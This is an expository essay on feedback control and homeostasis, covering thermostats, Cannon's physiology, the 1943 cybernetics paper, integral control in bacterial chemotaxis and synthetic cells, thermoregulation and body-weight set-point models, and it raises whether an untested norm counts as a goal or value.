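# Homeostatic goals in organisms and machines, and whether an untested norm is a value

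## Feedback, homeostasis and the idea of a built-in norm

Many systems, living and manufactured, hold some quantity close to a particular level. A thermostat does this with room temperature, and the human body does it with its own temperature and blood glucose. Engineers call the usual mechanism negative feedback, and physiologists call the body's upkeep of its internal conditions homeostasis. Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, took shape in the 1940s, and its founders thought such mechanisms had the simplest kind of goal.

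A system of this kind corrects toward a level called its norm, which engineers call a set point or reference. A norm can be a single figure or a range. It is part of how the system works, whether or not anybody chose it, and the surroundings may be so steady that the system never has to make a correction. It is puzzling to call a norm a goal if it has never visibly affected what the system does, and more puzzling to call it a value.

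### The parts of a feedback loop

A room thermostat set to 20 °C, the norm, has all the parts of a feedback loop. The room's temperature is the controlled variable, the quantity that the loop keeps near the norm. A sensor, such as a metal strip that bends as it warms, registers the temperature. The error is the difference between the sensed temperature and the norm, so at 18 °C it is two degrees. The error switches on an effector, here a heater, and the heat changes the temperature that the sensor registers next, so the causes run in a circle. In *An historical essay on cybernetics*, Asaro describes negative feedback as a mechanism's ability to calculate a correction from the distance between the result of its action and a goal specified in advance, and to act to reduce that distance. Positive feedback enlarges the deviation, as when a microphone stands too near its own loudspeaker and the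 sound builds to a howl.

If somebody opens a window in January, the cold air is a disturbance, an influence that would move the controlled variable if the system did not oppose it. *Living Control Systems* (Powers, 1989) shows a generic loop in which disturbances enter between the system's output and its sensor. The sensor therefore registers the combined effect of the output and the disturbance, never the disturbance alone.

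The heat that the heater supplies to offset the cold air is corrective effort. A powerful heater may burn a lot of fuel to hold the room at 20 °C all night with the window open, so effort can be high while a thermometer on the wall shows no error. A norm is under strain when a disturbance causes error or corrective effort, and it is unstressed when there is neither, as on a mild day when the air outside is also at 20 °C. Error concerns only the sensed temperature, so if a candle is burning under the sensor, the room can grow cold without causing any error.

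People built devices of this kind long before there was any theory of them. Ktesibios of Alexandria built a water clock with a float that opened a valve when the water in a vessel sank and closed it when the water returned to its level. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter of Cziko's book *The Things We Do*, dates the clock to the third century BC; Bechtel and Bich (2024), in *Rediscovering Bernard and Cannon*, date it to the second. In 1788 James Watt added a governor to the steam engine, a pair of spinning weights that swung outward as the engine sped up, reducing its steam supply. The mathematics of control, which James Clerk Maxwell applied to governors in 1868, describes how closely such a loop can hold its variable and when it will overshoot.

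### The steady interior of the body

Physiologists came to the same subject by studying blood. The French physiologist Claude Bernard held that the tissues of a higher animal live in the plasma and lymph that bathe them, not in the outside air. He called these fluids the *milieu intérieur*, or internal environment. In lectures published in 1878, he distinguished three forms of life: latent, "oscillating" and free. Seeds have latent life. Plants, invertebrates and cold-blooded vertebrates have oscillating life, because their activity rises and falls with their surroundings. Birds and mammals have free life, because they keep their internal water, heat, oxygen and reserves fairly constant and can live in much the same way in summer and winter.

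Walter Cannon, a physiologist at Harvard, coined the word homeostasis in 1926 and set the idea out at length in 1929. He wanted a new word because "equilibrium" already had an exact meaning for closed systems in which known forces balance, whereas a body is open to its surroundings and stays steady through many coordinated reactions. He based the first half of the word on the Greek for "similar" rather than "same" because the conditions he had in mind vary.

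Cannon used blood glucose as his example. The norm in this case is a range, which his figures put at 70 to 130 milligrams per decilitre. Above 130, some of the glucose floods into loose connective tissue, and the liver and muscles store some as glycogen. Glucose spills over into the kidneys only above 180. Below 70, glycogen turns back into glucose. Serious symptoms appear only at around 45, which leaves a margin of safety below the normal range.

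Textbooks have since tended to equate homeostasis with negative feedback to a set point. Bechtel and Bich argue that this narrows Cannon's idea, and the glucose case supports them. In Cannon's account, glucose floods into connective tissue and later flows out again without any part of the body comparing a reading with a stored figure. The body's organisation is enough to bring the level back. A norm fixed in this way, with no part that records it, is an implicit norm. Their reading also shifts attention from the mechanism to the benefit of steadiness, which is that the organism can carry out the activities that keep it alive.

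A remark Cannon made in 1925 bears directly on untested norms. He wrote that a steady state in a body exposed to so many disturbances is itself evidence of agencies that keep the balance, or that stand "ready to act" to keep it. He included the second possibility because in some cases a quantity drifts within limits, perhaps under simple chemical adjustment, and the more elaborate physiological agencies act only once it passes those limits. On this account, a body can contain defences that remain inactive while conditions are moderate.

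### The 1943 classification of behaviour

Arturo Rosenblueth, a Mexican physiologist who had worked with Cannon at Harvard, wrote the founding paper of cybernetics with the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow. Wiener and Bigelow had spent part of the war trying to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. Pickering writes in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the device was not a success, but that it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as closing the gap between a present state and an intended one.

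In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) examined an object's output and how it related to the input, leaving aside the object's internal structure. They then divided behaviour in four steps.

Behaviour is active when the object supplies the energy for its output, and passive when it does not. A thrown stone is passive, and so is a soaring bird, which steers using energy that stays in the air around it.

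"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" divides active behaviour into purposeful and random. Behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in time or space, to some other object or event. The paper concedes that "may be interpreted" is vague and defends the distinction with examples. Engineers design a roulette wheel specifically to be purposeless. A clock's designer has a purpose, and the clock moves in an orderly way, but its movement doesn't tend toward a final condition. A person can use a gun for a purpose but can also fire it at random, so reaching a goal is not part of how the gun itself works. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism, by contrast, has what the paper calls an intrinsic purpose.

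Purposeful behaviour may or may not use feedback. The torpedo receives signals from its target throughout its run and uses them to correct its course. A snake strikes at a frog too fast for signals from its eyes to reach its muscles in time to alter the strike. Rosenblueth and his co-authors reserved the old philosophical word "teleological", meaning directed to an end, for purposeful behaviour with feedback.

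The last division in "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" concerns prediction. An amoeba merely follows the source it reacts to. A cat chasing a mouse runs toward where the mouse is going to be, which the paper calls first-order prediction. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires second-order prediction, because the thrower must foresee the paths of both the stone and the target.

One reason to tie purpose to error is that it distinguishes a torpedo from a gun. Both have makers and users with purposes of their own, but only the torpedo's distance from the target governs what it does next, and this is a fact about the torpedo, whatever anyone wants from it. Another reason is that scientists had come to distrust talk of purpose because it seemed to require a future event to cause a present one. Control by error doesn't require this, because the error exists and acts in the present, and a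 fully deterministic machine can be controlled this way.

They also compared a light-seeking machine with badly damped feedback to a patient with damage to the cerebellum. The machine overshoots its target, corrects too far the other way, and swings ever more widely until it misses. The patient does much the same when he tries to bring a glass of water to his mouth, and spills it. They thought the likeness suggested that voluntary movement and the machine's pursuit work on the same principle, but they offered the analogy only as a suggestion about what the cerebellum does.

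Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, but in the same passage they allowed for purposeful behaviour without it. Their snake example is perhaps consistent with the general claim, because the snake sees the frog before it strikes, and they required signals from the goal only "at some time". Their other example, a machine that somebody has set to hit a luminous object although it cannot detect light, is harder to reconcile with the claim. The machine never receives a signal from the goal, and its purpose seems to come from a person, as the gun's does.

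### A system in which no error occurs

The 1943 paper mentions neither thermostats nor homeostasis, and its main examples all start away from their goals. The torpedo is launched at a distance from its target, so it has an error to correct from the start. A homeostatic system, by contrast, can start at its norm and stay there.

Two imaginary chambers lie deep in a mine, where the surrounding rock keeps the air at exactly 20 °C. Each has a heater and a thermostat set to 20 °C, but in one chamber the wire to the heater has been cut. After ten years, both temperature records show a constant 20 °C, and neither heater has ever come on. An observer who can consult only inputs and outputs has no grounds for calling either system purposeful, or for telling them apart. Yet if cold air entered both chambers, only the heater with the intact wire would start.

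A defender of control by error could respond to the case of the working chamber in three ways. The first is to deny that the chamber has any goal until the first error arises, which implies that the cold air creates the goal. The second is to reply that the thermostat has been comparing all along and that the heater is off *because* the difference is zero, so an error of zero still controls the output. That seems a fair reply for a thermostat. It is less persuasive for Cannon's idle agencies, which may do nothing until a quantity passes a limit, and for implicit norms, which may involve no comparison. The third is to ground the goal in what the system would do if something disturbed it. The working chamber then has a latent goal, a norm that it would defend but has never had to. On this account, however, an observer can no longer identify a purpose from the behaviour that actually takes place.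 Being able to do so was the attraction of the 1943 definition, which the philosopher Richard Taylor soon attacked.

Perfect regulation does not avoid this difficulty. *Ashby Ch 12*, a set of reading notes on a textbook by the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, gives his argument that a regulator that responds only to error cannot be perfect, because it detects a disturbance only through the error the disturbance causes. If such a regulator has never been in error, probably nothing has disturbed it.

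### Norm, goal, function and value

Much of the dispute over such cases depends on four words that are easily confused. A **norm** is the level or range toward which a feedback system corrects its controlled variable, and calling it a norm does not imply approval. A **goal** is an end state toward which behaviour is directed, meaning that the system reaches or keeps it from varied starting points and despite disturbances. Cyberneticists took every norm to be a goal, but that is a thesis that someone who understands both words can reject.

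A **function** is what a thing is for, or what it contributes to a larger whole. The clock and the gun each have a function but no goal of their own. A thing's function can also differ from its norm. If somebody knocks the thermostat's dial to 35 °C, the norm becomes 35 °C, but the function is still to keep people comfortable, which the thermostat now fails to do. The thermostat in the chamber with the cut wire still has its function, though the installation no longer corrects toward anything.

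Finally, a **value** is a state that is good for a system or that the system cares about. Engineers also call any reading a value, but that is a different sense. A system can hold a state steady without that state being a value. Principia Cybernetica Web gives the example of a balance of power between two countries, a homeostatic outcome that presumably neither desires. It also describes families whose members keep one another in a pattern that none of them still prefers and none can escape. Even an organism's own norm can be bad for it. When a body maintains a temperature one or two degrees higher during an infection, the fever may help, but Bechtel and Bich point out that a rise of four or five degrees does not serve the same end.

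Each of these distinctions is harder to apply to a norm that has never been tested. Where in a system is such a norm if no part records it, and how could anyone discover it when ordinary behaviour gives no sign of it? Is it a real goal before anything has tested it, or only a potential one? If it is a goal, it might belong to a designer, to the evolutionary history that shaped the organism, or to the system itself. What more, if anything, would a norm need before it counted as good for its bearer or as something its bearer cares about, and could an engineered controller or an artificial agent have it?

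## How a feedback loop keeps a variable near its norm

Few feedback loops hold their variable exactly at the norm. How close a loop gets depends on the rule that turns error into output. A room heater with a norm of 20 °C could use any of several rules, and the room's temperature would respond differently to cold weather under each.

### Proportional control

A proportional controller makes its output a fixed multiple of the error. Let r be the norm, T the temperature of the room and T_out the temperature outside. The heater's output, u, is easiest to measure in degrees of warming, meaning how far above the outside temperature that output would eventually hold the room. The rule is then

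u = K(r − T)

where K, the gain, is the number of degrees of warming that the heater supplies for each degree of error. Once the room has settled, its temperature is the outside temperature plus the warming:

T = T_out + K(r − T)

Moving the terms in T to one side gives T(1 + K) = T_out + K·r, and therefore

T = (T_out + K·r) / (1 + K)

The settled temperature is a weighted average of the norm and the outside temperature, in which the norm counts K times as much. If the norm r is 20 °C and K is 9, the room settles at 180/10, or 18 °C, when it is 0 °C outside. At −10 °C outside, it settles at 170/10, or 17 °C. The 10-degree drop outside would have cooled an unheated room by 10 degrees, but it cools this one by 1 degree. When it is 20 °C outside, the room is also at 20 °C, and both the error and the heater's output are zero.

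On the freezing day, the remaining error of two degrees keeps the heater running and, multiplied by the gain of 9, gives the 18 degrees of warming the room needs. If the room reached 20 °C, the heater would switch off and the room would cool again. The error is (r − T_out)/(1 + K), so a higher gain K shrinks it, but no finite gain removes it. With K = 99, the room would settle at 19.8 °C.

### Integral control

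An integral controller goes on changing its output for as long as there is any error. Its rule fixes the rate at which the output changes:

du/dt = k(r − T)

The output at any moment therefore depends on the sum of all the errors so far. The University of Liège's glossary entry *Integral control* notes that people often call this the controller's memory, and that even a very small error will eventually move the output if it keeps the same sign. The output can stop changing only when T equals r. This holds for any outside temperature and any value of k, provided the loop is stable and the heater is powerful enough.

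The heater must keep working after the lasting error disappears. To hold the room at 20 °C when it is 0 °C outside, it must supply 20 degrees of warming for as long as the cold lasts.

| Outside temperature | Proportional control, K = 9 | Integral control |
|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | room 20 °C, output 0 | room 20 °C, output 0 |
| 0 °C | room 18 °C, output 18 | room 20 °C, output 20 |
| −10 °C | room 17 °C, output 27 | room 20 °C, output 30 |

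The norm is under strain in two of the three kinds of weather, and under integral control only the output shows it.

Integral control removes the error completely only if the disturbance stops changing. Suppose the temperature outside falls by one degree every hour. The output must then rise by one degree every hour, which requires a constant error of 1/k. If k is 2, meaning that each degree of error raises the output by two degrees an hour, the room stays half a degree too cold until the outside temperature levels off.

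### On-off control

Many household thermostats follow a cruder rule that allows a range instead of aiming for a single value. In *On the Difference between Physics and Biology*, Ellis and Kopel (2019) express this rule as two conditions. If the variable is below a minimum, the system acts to raise it, and if it is above a maximum, the system acts to lower it. Otherwise the system does nothing. The limits can depend on circumstances, such as whether an animal is asleep or running.

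If the band runs from 19 to 21 °C, the heater comes on at 19 and goes off at 21, and in cold weather the temperature moves up and down between the two. A heater that can supply 40 degrees of warming runs about half the time when it is 0 °C outside and about three quarters of the time at −10 °C. Colder weather makes the heater run longer but hardly affects the average indoor temperature. A temperature inside the band counts as no error, so it can drift there for years without the heater coming on, much as Cannon thought some of the body's defences stay idle until a quantity passes a limit.

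Ellis and Kopel present this branching rule as the form of the feedback circuits behind homeostasis, such as those that control blood pressure, core temperature and glucose. That seems too narrow, because living things also contain proportional and integral loops, which have no thresholds at which they start to act.

### How control fails

A loop with a sound norm and a working heater can still control badly if its information is old. Suppose that the heater with K = 9 responds to a reading taken an hour ago, and that the room settles fully within each hour. On a freezing day the balance point is still 18 °C. But if something warms the room slightly, to 18.1 °C, the heater will supply 9 × 1.9 degrees of warming, and the room will be at 17.1 °C an hour later. An hour after that it will be at 26.1 °C, because each deviation from the balance point is nine times as large as the last and in the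 opposite direction. The heater will then switch off, and the room will fall to freezing. With a gain below 1 the deviations would die away, but at K = 0.5 the room would settle at less than 7 °C. Real delays are usually shorter than the time a room takes to respond, so real heaters can use higher gains. Even so, the high gain needed for accuracy can make a delayed loop unstable.

The patient Rosenblueth and his co-authors described, whose hand swung more and more widely as it moved toward his mouth, showed the same kind of failure. Ellis and Kopel hold that natural selection has tuned the body's homeostatic systems so that they generally avoid such instability. If the 1943 comparison was right, injury can undo that tuning.

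Saturation is a different kind of failure, in which the effector reaches its limit. If the heater can supply at most 25 degrees of warming, then at −10 °C outside the room settles at 15 °C instead of 17 °C, and below about −8 °C each further one-degree drop outside lowers the room temperature by a full degree. The heater also cannot cool the room. On a day of 30 °C, the formula for proportional control gives a room temperature of 21 °C, but this would require nine degrees of cooling, so the actual room would be at 30 °C.

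Integral controllers also have a problem with saturation, which engineers call windup. While the heater is stuck at full power and the room at 15 °C, the five-degree error keeps adding to the stored sum. After ten hours the sum has grown by 50 degree-hours without affecting the heater. If the outside temperature then rises to 0 °C, the heater stays at full power and holds the room at 25 °C for about another ten hours, until errors in the opposite direction cancel the excess.

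A feedback loop cannot correct for a faulty sensor. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, another chapter of Cziko's book *The Things We Do*, makes the general point that a control system controls what it senses. If the heater's sensor reads two degrees too high, an integral controller will hold the reading at 20 °C and the room at 18 °C indefinitely, and the measured error will be zero. If the sensor sticks at 19 °C, the controller will raise its output until the heater reaches full power, however hot the room becomes.

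### Why error alone is not enough

Ashby argued that a regulator that responds only to error cannot be perfect, even if its loop has none of these faults. A perfect regulator would keep its variable at the norm whatever happened, so its sensor would give the same reading on a freezing day as on a mild one. With no other information, the regulator would have to produce the same output on both days. But the freezing day requires 20 degrees of warming and the mild day requires none, so the same output can't keep the variable at its norm on both.

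Integral control also removes an error only after it has occurred. The change in output equals k times the accumulated error. When the outside temperature drops from 0 to −10 °C, the output must rise by 10 degrees. If k is 2 per hour, the room must accumulate a net 5 degree-hours of cold, which might be one degree for five hours. A larger k reduces this total but brings a loop with a delay closer to oscillation.

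A regulator can avoid the limit by responding to the disturbance itself, before the controlled variable has moved. Engineers call this feedforward, or anticipatory control. A heater with a thermometer on the outside wall could follow the rule u = r − T_out, supplying 20 degrees of warming when it is 0 °C outside and 30 degrees when it is −10 °C. If the heat arrives as fast as the cold does, the room stays at 20 °C.

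This works only as well as the rule fits the building. If the heater delivers 90 per cent of the warming that the rule assumes, the room will be at 18 °C when it is 0 °C outside and at 17 °C when it is −10 °C, the same temperatures the proportional heater produced. But the proportional heater would also have responded to an open window, which the outdoor thermometer would not detect.

Cziko's example of a car's cruise control shows how much error-driven control can do without anticipation. The device senses only speed. It cannot detect a hill, a headwind, a heavy trailer, a tyre losing air or a fouled spark plug, yet it holds the car near 65 miles per hour through all of them by changing the fuel supply. A passenger can predict when the car will arrive but not how much fuel it will use. *The Things We Do* suggests that a human driver who watches the speedometer may not need to perceive the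 disturbances either. That is reasonable when a small, brief error does no harm, but if even a brief error would be harmful, a regulator needs some way to anticipate disturbances. Engineers often combine anticipation with feedback that corrects whatever the anticipation misses.

If a regulator acts only in response to error, a record without error suggests that nothing disturbed it. A regulator that anticipates disturbances well could have the same record after a lifetime of counteracting them.

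### Integral control in a swimming bacterium

Bacterial chemotaxis, in which bacteria steer by the chemicals around them, is one of the best-studied cases of biological control. *Escherichia coli* swims in straight runs of about a second, broken by tumbles of about a tenth of a second that leave it facing in a random direction. It is too small to compare the concentration of a chemical at its two ends, so it steers by whether the concentration rises or falls as it swims. When the concentration of an attractant, a substance it swims towards, rises, the bacterium tumbles less often and so tends to keep going the same way. If the concentration then stays at the higher level, the tumbling frequency returns to its earlier level within minutes. This return, called adaptation, keeps the bacterium responsive to small changes in concentration across five orders of magnitude, according to Biocircuits'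 *Exact adaptation in the chemotaxis pathway*.

The machinery is a set of receptors on the cell's surface and a handful of proteins. An active receptor complex passes phosphate to a protein called CheY, which makes the motors more likely to reverse and cause a tumble. Attractant makes the receptors less active in a fraction of the time that adaptation takes. A slower process counteracts this. The enzyme CheR attaches small chemical tags called methyl groups to the receptors, which makes them more active, and the enzyme CheB removes the tags.

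It is not obvious why this should bring activity back to exactly its old level. If CheB removed tags from active and inactive receptors alike, Biocircuits shows, the cell would need precisely the right amounts of the enzymes for any one pair of concentrations, and would miss with any other pair. In 1997 Naama Barkai and Stanislas Leibler proposed a design without this weakness. CheB acts only on active receptors, and CheR is so scarce, with about one molecule to every twenty receptor complexes, that it works at a constant rate all the time. Let m be the total number of tags and A the activity. A simplified form of the model is then

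dm/dt = V_R − V_B · A/(K_B + A)

where V_R is CheR's constant rate, V_B is CheB's maximum rate, and K_B is the activity at which CheB works at half its maximum. When the number of tags has stopped changing,

A = K_B · V_R/(V_B − V_R)

provided that V_B is greater than V_R. The concentration of attractant does not appear in this expression, so it has no effect on the level to which activity returns.

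In *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000) recognised this as integral control. The tags correspond to the heater's stored sum. When attractant lowers the activity, CheB slows down while CheR carries on, so tags build up until activity returns to the level where the two rates match. The number of tags then stays higher for as long as the attractant remains. The rate at which tags build up is a curved function of the error rather than a fixed multiple of it, but the error is still removed because the rate is zero only when the error is zero. Yi and colleagues showed that integral control is part of the structure of the Barkai-Leibler model. They also argued that some form of integral control is necessary if adaptation is to stay perfect when the amounts and reaction rates of the proteins vary.

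Mello and Tu (2014), in *Perfect and near perfect adaptation in a model of bacterial chemotaxis*, calculate how much tagging is needed to offset attractant while it remains present. In their more complete model, a receptor can carry up to four tags. About 3 per cent of receptors carry all four when there is no attractant, rising to about 25 per cent when attractant occupies every receptor. The concentration of phosphate-carrying CheY, which governs tumbling, differs by less than 1 per cent between the two conditions.

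In 1999, Uri Alon and colleagues tested the robustness of adaptation by engineering bacteria whose CheR levels they could adjust. Biocircuits describes the range as about two orders of magnitude, but the measurements it plots run from roughly 0.4 to 5.7 times the natural amount, which is about fifteenfold. The precision of adaptation, where 1 is an exact return, stayed between about 0.8 and 1.2. As CheR increased, the ordinary tumbling frequency rose from 0.19 to 0.65 per second, and the time needed to adapt fell from 22 minutes to 1 minute. The bacteria returned fairly accurately to their norm, but the norm depended on how much CheR they had. *Design and Diversity in Bacterial Chemotaxis* explains that the rates of adding and removing tags match at only one level of activity, which is set by the cell's chemistry.

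Real bacteria probably fall somewhat short of perfect adaptation. Mello and Tu question whether CheR works at a constant rate, and they derive six conditions that their model must meet for adaptation to be perfect. One of these, which they credit to Yi and colleagues, is that the ratio between the working rates of the two enzymes must be the same however many tags a receptor carries. Doubling one of those ratios produced errors of up to about 25 per cent, and breaking certain other conditions could produce errors as large or larger. With the standard estimates of protein amounts and reaction rates, however, some violations hardly mattered, and a fiftyfold change in CheR caused an error of under 3 per cent. So integral control is necessary for perfect adaptation, but a cell can come close under looser conditions. *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect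 Adaptation* suggests that perfect adaptation may be extremely rare and that near-perfect adaptation may be good enough for a cell.

Dufour, Fu and colleagues (2014), in *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, point out that feedback guarantees a return to the resting state only when the input stays constant. They add that a swimming bacterium changes its own input, which can keep its sensors working away from that state. The norm of this loop is a constant tumbling frequency, but the loop's function is to help the bacterium find food. Departures from the norm would be a fault in a heater, but they steer the bacterium towards food. The return to the norm is useful because it leaves the cell ready to respond to the next change.

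### Engineered controllers in cells

Biologists have since built integral controllers of their own. Aoki, Lillacci and colleagues (2019), in *A universal biomolecular integral feedback controller for robust perfect adaptation*, put one into *E. coli* using two proteins, SigW and RsiW, that bind to each other and cancel out one for one. SigW switches on the gene for the protein under control, and that protein in turn increases the production of RsiW. If the cell makes SigW at a constant rate μ, and makes RsiW at a rate θ times the amount X of the controlled protein, then

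d(SigW − RsiW)/dt = μ − θX

because each cancellation removes one molecule of both. The difference between the two proteins is the stored sum, and it stops changing only when X = μ/θ. The experimenters could raise this norm with a chemical that increased the production of SigW, or lower it with arabinose, a sugar that increased the production of RsiW.

To disturb the system, the experimenters made the cells produce an enzyme that breaks down the controlled protein. The protein's level hardly changed in cells with the full loop, but in cells without the feedback connection it fell by more than 40 per cent under most of the conditions tested. In another version, the circuit controlled an enzyme that the bacteria needed for growth. When the experimenters cooled the cultures from 37 to 30 °C, bacteria with the loop kept growing at the same rate at the setting tested, while bacteria without it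 slowed markedly. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Synthetic robust perfect adaptation achieved by negative feedback coupling*, later achieved the same kind of adaptation with a different design, which joins negative feedback to weak positive feedback.

The circuit that Aoki and colleagues built adapted perfectly to the protein-destroying enzyme only over about a threefold range of output, partly because genes can produce protein only so fast, which is a form of saturation. Growth also dilutes the two controller proteins, so the stored sum slowly leaks away. A leak at rate γ changes the rule for integral control to du/dt = k(r − T) − γu, and the controller's output u then settles at (k/γ)(r − T). This is proportional control with a gain of k/γ, so a small error remains whenever u is not zero. Simulations by Aoki and colleagues indicated that with realistic rates this error could be negligible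 in practice.

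## Where a norm is held and what can change it

Changing a norm is easy if some part of the system records it. A digital thermostat stores the number 20 and subtracts each temperature reading from it, so typing in 22 changes the norm and nothing else. *Nutrigenomics of Body Weight Regulation* similarly compares a set point for body weight to a cruise-control setting, which does not depend on how the system is running and stays the same until something readjusts it.

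A norm can also exist without a record. In an older kind of thermostat, a strip of two bonded metals bends as it warms, and at 20 °C it pulls away from an electrical contact and the heater goes off. If the contact cannot move, the device stores no number and performs no subtraction. Its norm is implicit in the choice of metals, the length of the strip and the position of the contact, and changing any of these would change the norm. The tumbling frequency of *E. coli* is implicit too, since the rates of two enzymes determine it and no molecule records it.

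Two opposed responses can also jointly set a norm. Suppose a well-insulated room has a heater whose output falls as the room warms, reaching zero at 25 °C, and a cooler whose output falls as the room cools, reaching zero at 15 °C. If both outputs change by the same amount per degree, they cancel out at 20 °C, and the room returns to that temperature after a brief disturbance even though neither machine is set to it. Doubling the cooler's output at every temperature would move the balance to about 18.3 °C, although both machines would still cut out at the same temperatures.

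A system can therefore regulate a variable without any part that represents the goal, as long as its output changes in the right direction when the variable changes, such as more heat when the room cools and less when it warms. The influences on the variable then balance at some level, which depends on the whole arrangement. The contact's position doesn't represent 20 °C just because moving it changes the norm. Fitting a longer strip would also change the norm, and it would be odd to call the strip's length a record of 20 °C. A dial is a better candidate for a representation because its only function is to vary the norm while everything else stays fixed, and because people or other devices can read it. The difference seems to be one of degree, since a contact on an adjusting screw is already a crude dial.

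### Core temperature and fever

Romanovsky (2007), in *Thermoregulation*, argues that each response that controls core temperature, such as shivering, burning brown fat or widening the blood vessels of the skin, belongs to a separate loop with its own sensors, nerve pathways and threshold. He rejects physiologists' long-standing description of the brain as a kind of digital thermostat, in which a network averages the temperatures sensed in the skin and the interior, compares the average with a reference and signals the organs that produce or shed heat.

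The account draws on a model by Kobayashi and colleagues. A sensory neuron fires when the temperature around its sensitive part reaches a threshold, and a chain of other neurons passes the signal to an effector. If enough of these neurons fire, the response occurs. No network calculates an average temperature or compares anything with a reference. Skin temperatures, which vary widely, act as feedforward signals that let the body respond before its core starts to cool or warm.

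Separate loops could easily work against each other, for example by making the body shiver and sweat at once. Romanovsky thinks they avoid this mainly because they all depend on body temperature. Suppose that the skin's vessels narrow when the core falls below 36.8 °C and that shivering starts below 36.2 °C. If the narrowed vessels save enough heat, the core never reaches 36.2 °C and shivering never starts. The response that uses less energy therefore comes first, without any coordinator.

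Part of the evidence for separate loops is anatomical. Researchers have not found the supposed coordinating network, and a distinct group of neurons controls each effector. Rats need an intact preoptic area, a region of the hypothalamus at the base of the brain, for their involuntary responses to heat and cold, but not for seeking warm or cool places.

Other evidence comes from thresholds that shift by different amounts. In endotoxin shock, a dangerous reaction to bacterial toxins, the brain temperature at which cold makes an animal produce extra heat falls by about 2 °C, while the temperature at which the vessels in a rat's tail widen to release heat falls by a few tenths of a degree at most. If a single reference had moved, both thresholds should have moved with it. Critics reply that in shock the body needs narrow vessels to keep up its blood pressure, so it can't use them to control temperature.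 Romanovsky answers that the thresholds still changed independently, whatever the reason. A single controller with an override for blood pressure could still account for this one case, but his argument is stronger because it rests on a larger body of data in which thresholds shift independently.

He proposes calling the regulated temperature a "balance point" because "set point" suggests a reference signal, which he believes does not exist. *The thermoregulation system and how it works* (2018) presents the arrangement of independent loops as a consensus. But Cheung's *Thermoregulatory control remains controversial* describes three competing models, two of which treat temperature as the regulated variable.

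Fever is a familiar example of a change in a norm. A runner whose temperature has reached 39 °C sweats because the body opposes the heat as a disturbance. A patient whose temperature is rising to 39 °C shivers and asks for blankets. According to the single-set-point model, infection has raised the reference from 37 to 39 °C, so the brain treats 37 °C as too cold. When the reference returns to normal, 39 °C is too hot and the patient sweats.

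Separate loops can produce the same sequence if infection raises their thresholds together. Shivering then begins at a temperature that would normally cause no response, sweating begins only at a higher temperature than usual, and the balance point between them rises. But the thresholds need not all rise by the same amount or through the same pathway. Two regions of the rodent brain seem to help produce heat in response to a bacterial toxin or to prostaglandin E2, a chemical that brings on fever, but not in response to cold. If fever were just the ordinary cold response with a higher reference, both would probably use the same brain regions. The finding favours separate loops, though Romanovsky himself treats such selective recruitment as speculative.

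### Three models of body weight

An average 45-year-old man in western Europe uses about 5,180 megajoules (MJ) of energy in a year. If he gains the typical half a kilogram, he has eaten only about 13.8 MJ, or 0.27 per cent, more than he used. In *Set points, settling points and some alternative models*, Speakman, Levitsky and colleagues (2011) compare several models, some of which need no finely tuned control system, though they note that people often take such a close match as proof of one.

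In the set-point model, which Kennedy proposed in 1953, fat tissue sends the brain a signal, the brain compares it with a target, and any difference changes appetite and energy expenditure. In 1994 researchers discovered leptin, a hormone released by fat cells that could be this signal. People whose leptin gene doesn't work are extremely hungry and become very obese. The model predicts that after dieting or overeating, the body actively drives weight back to its old level.

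The settling-point model compares the body's energy stores to a lake. Rain flows in at a rate that doesn't depend on the lake's depth, and water flows out faster as the lake deepens. The level settles where the two flows match. Speakman and colleagues imagine a 70 kg man who eats and burns 12 MJ a day, then cuts his intake to 9 MJ. As he loses weight, his body burns less energy, until he is burning 9 MJ a day and stops losing weight. If he goes back to eating 12 MJ, he returns to 70 kg. An observer could easily conclude that his body had been defending that weight, although the model has no target weight.

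The lake's level isn't a norm of the lake in the way that 20 °C is a norm of the metal-strip thermostat, because the weather fixes the level as much as the lake does. If someone removes a few thousand buckets of water, the old level comes back. But if the rainfall doubles permanently, the level rises until outflow matches the new inflow, and nothing opposes the change.

A single formula can express both models. Let W be weight and eW the energy a person spends in a day. Let B be what the person would eat in a given food environment if weight had no effect on appetite. Now add a set point r, with a strength g that measures how far appetite falls for each kilogram above r:

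intake = B + g(r − W)

When intake equals expenditure,

W = (B + g·r)/(e + g)

This has the same form as the formula for the proportional heater. Weight settles at a weighted average of the set point r and the settling level B/e. It settles at B/e when g is zero and approaches r as g grows. Suppose the man's set point is 70 kg and tastier food raises B by a fifth, from 12 to 14.4 MJ. He would settle at 84 kg if g were zero, 77 kg if g equalled e, and 73.5 kg if g were three times e.

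The rule for intake can also be written as (B + g·r) − gW, where B and r appear only in the bracketed sum. A brain with a stored target of 70 kg could therefore produce the same intake at every weight as a brain with no target, whose appetite falls as fat increases. Richer food and a higher set point would also have indistinguishable effects. *Rules for body fat interventions based on an operating point mechanism* (2023) describes a mechanism with no stored target. It places the steady level of fat where two curves cross, one showing how much fat a given intake maintains and the other how much an animal eats at a given level of fat.

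The dual-intervention-point model of body weight has a lower and an upper boundary. The body actively regains weight below the lower boundary, actively loses it above the upper one, and regulates it weakly or not at all in between. Unlike a thermostat with a tolerance band, the model has no target in the middle, and its two boundaries can move independently. In the model's evolutionary account, famine kept the lower boundary up and predators kept the upper one down. Once humans had little to fear from predators, random mutations let the upper boundary drift upward, further in some people than in others.

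| | Set point | Settling point | Dual intervention points |
|---|---|---|---|
| What fixes the level | a target, presumably in the brain | the balance of intake and expenditure | two boundaries, with the environment deciding in between |
| After a diet ends | appetite rises above its old level until the weight returns | weight drifts back as old eating habits resume | appetite rises only if weight fell below the lower boundary |
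| When food becomes richer | little change unless the target moves | weight rises to a new level | weight rises, at most to near the upper boundary |

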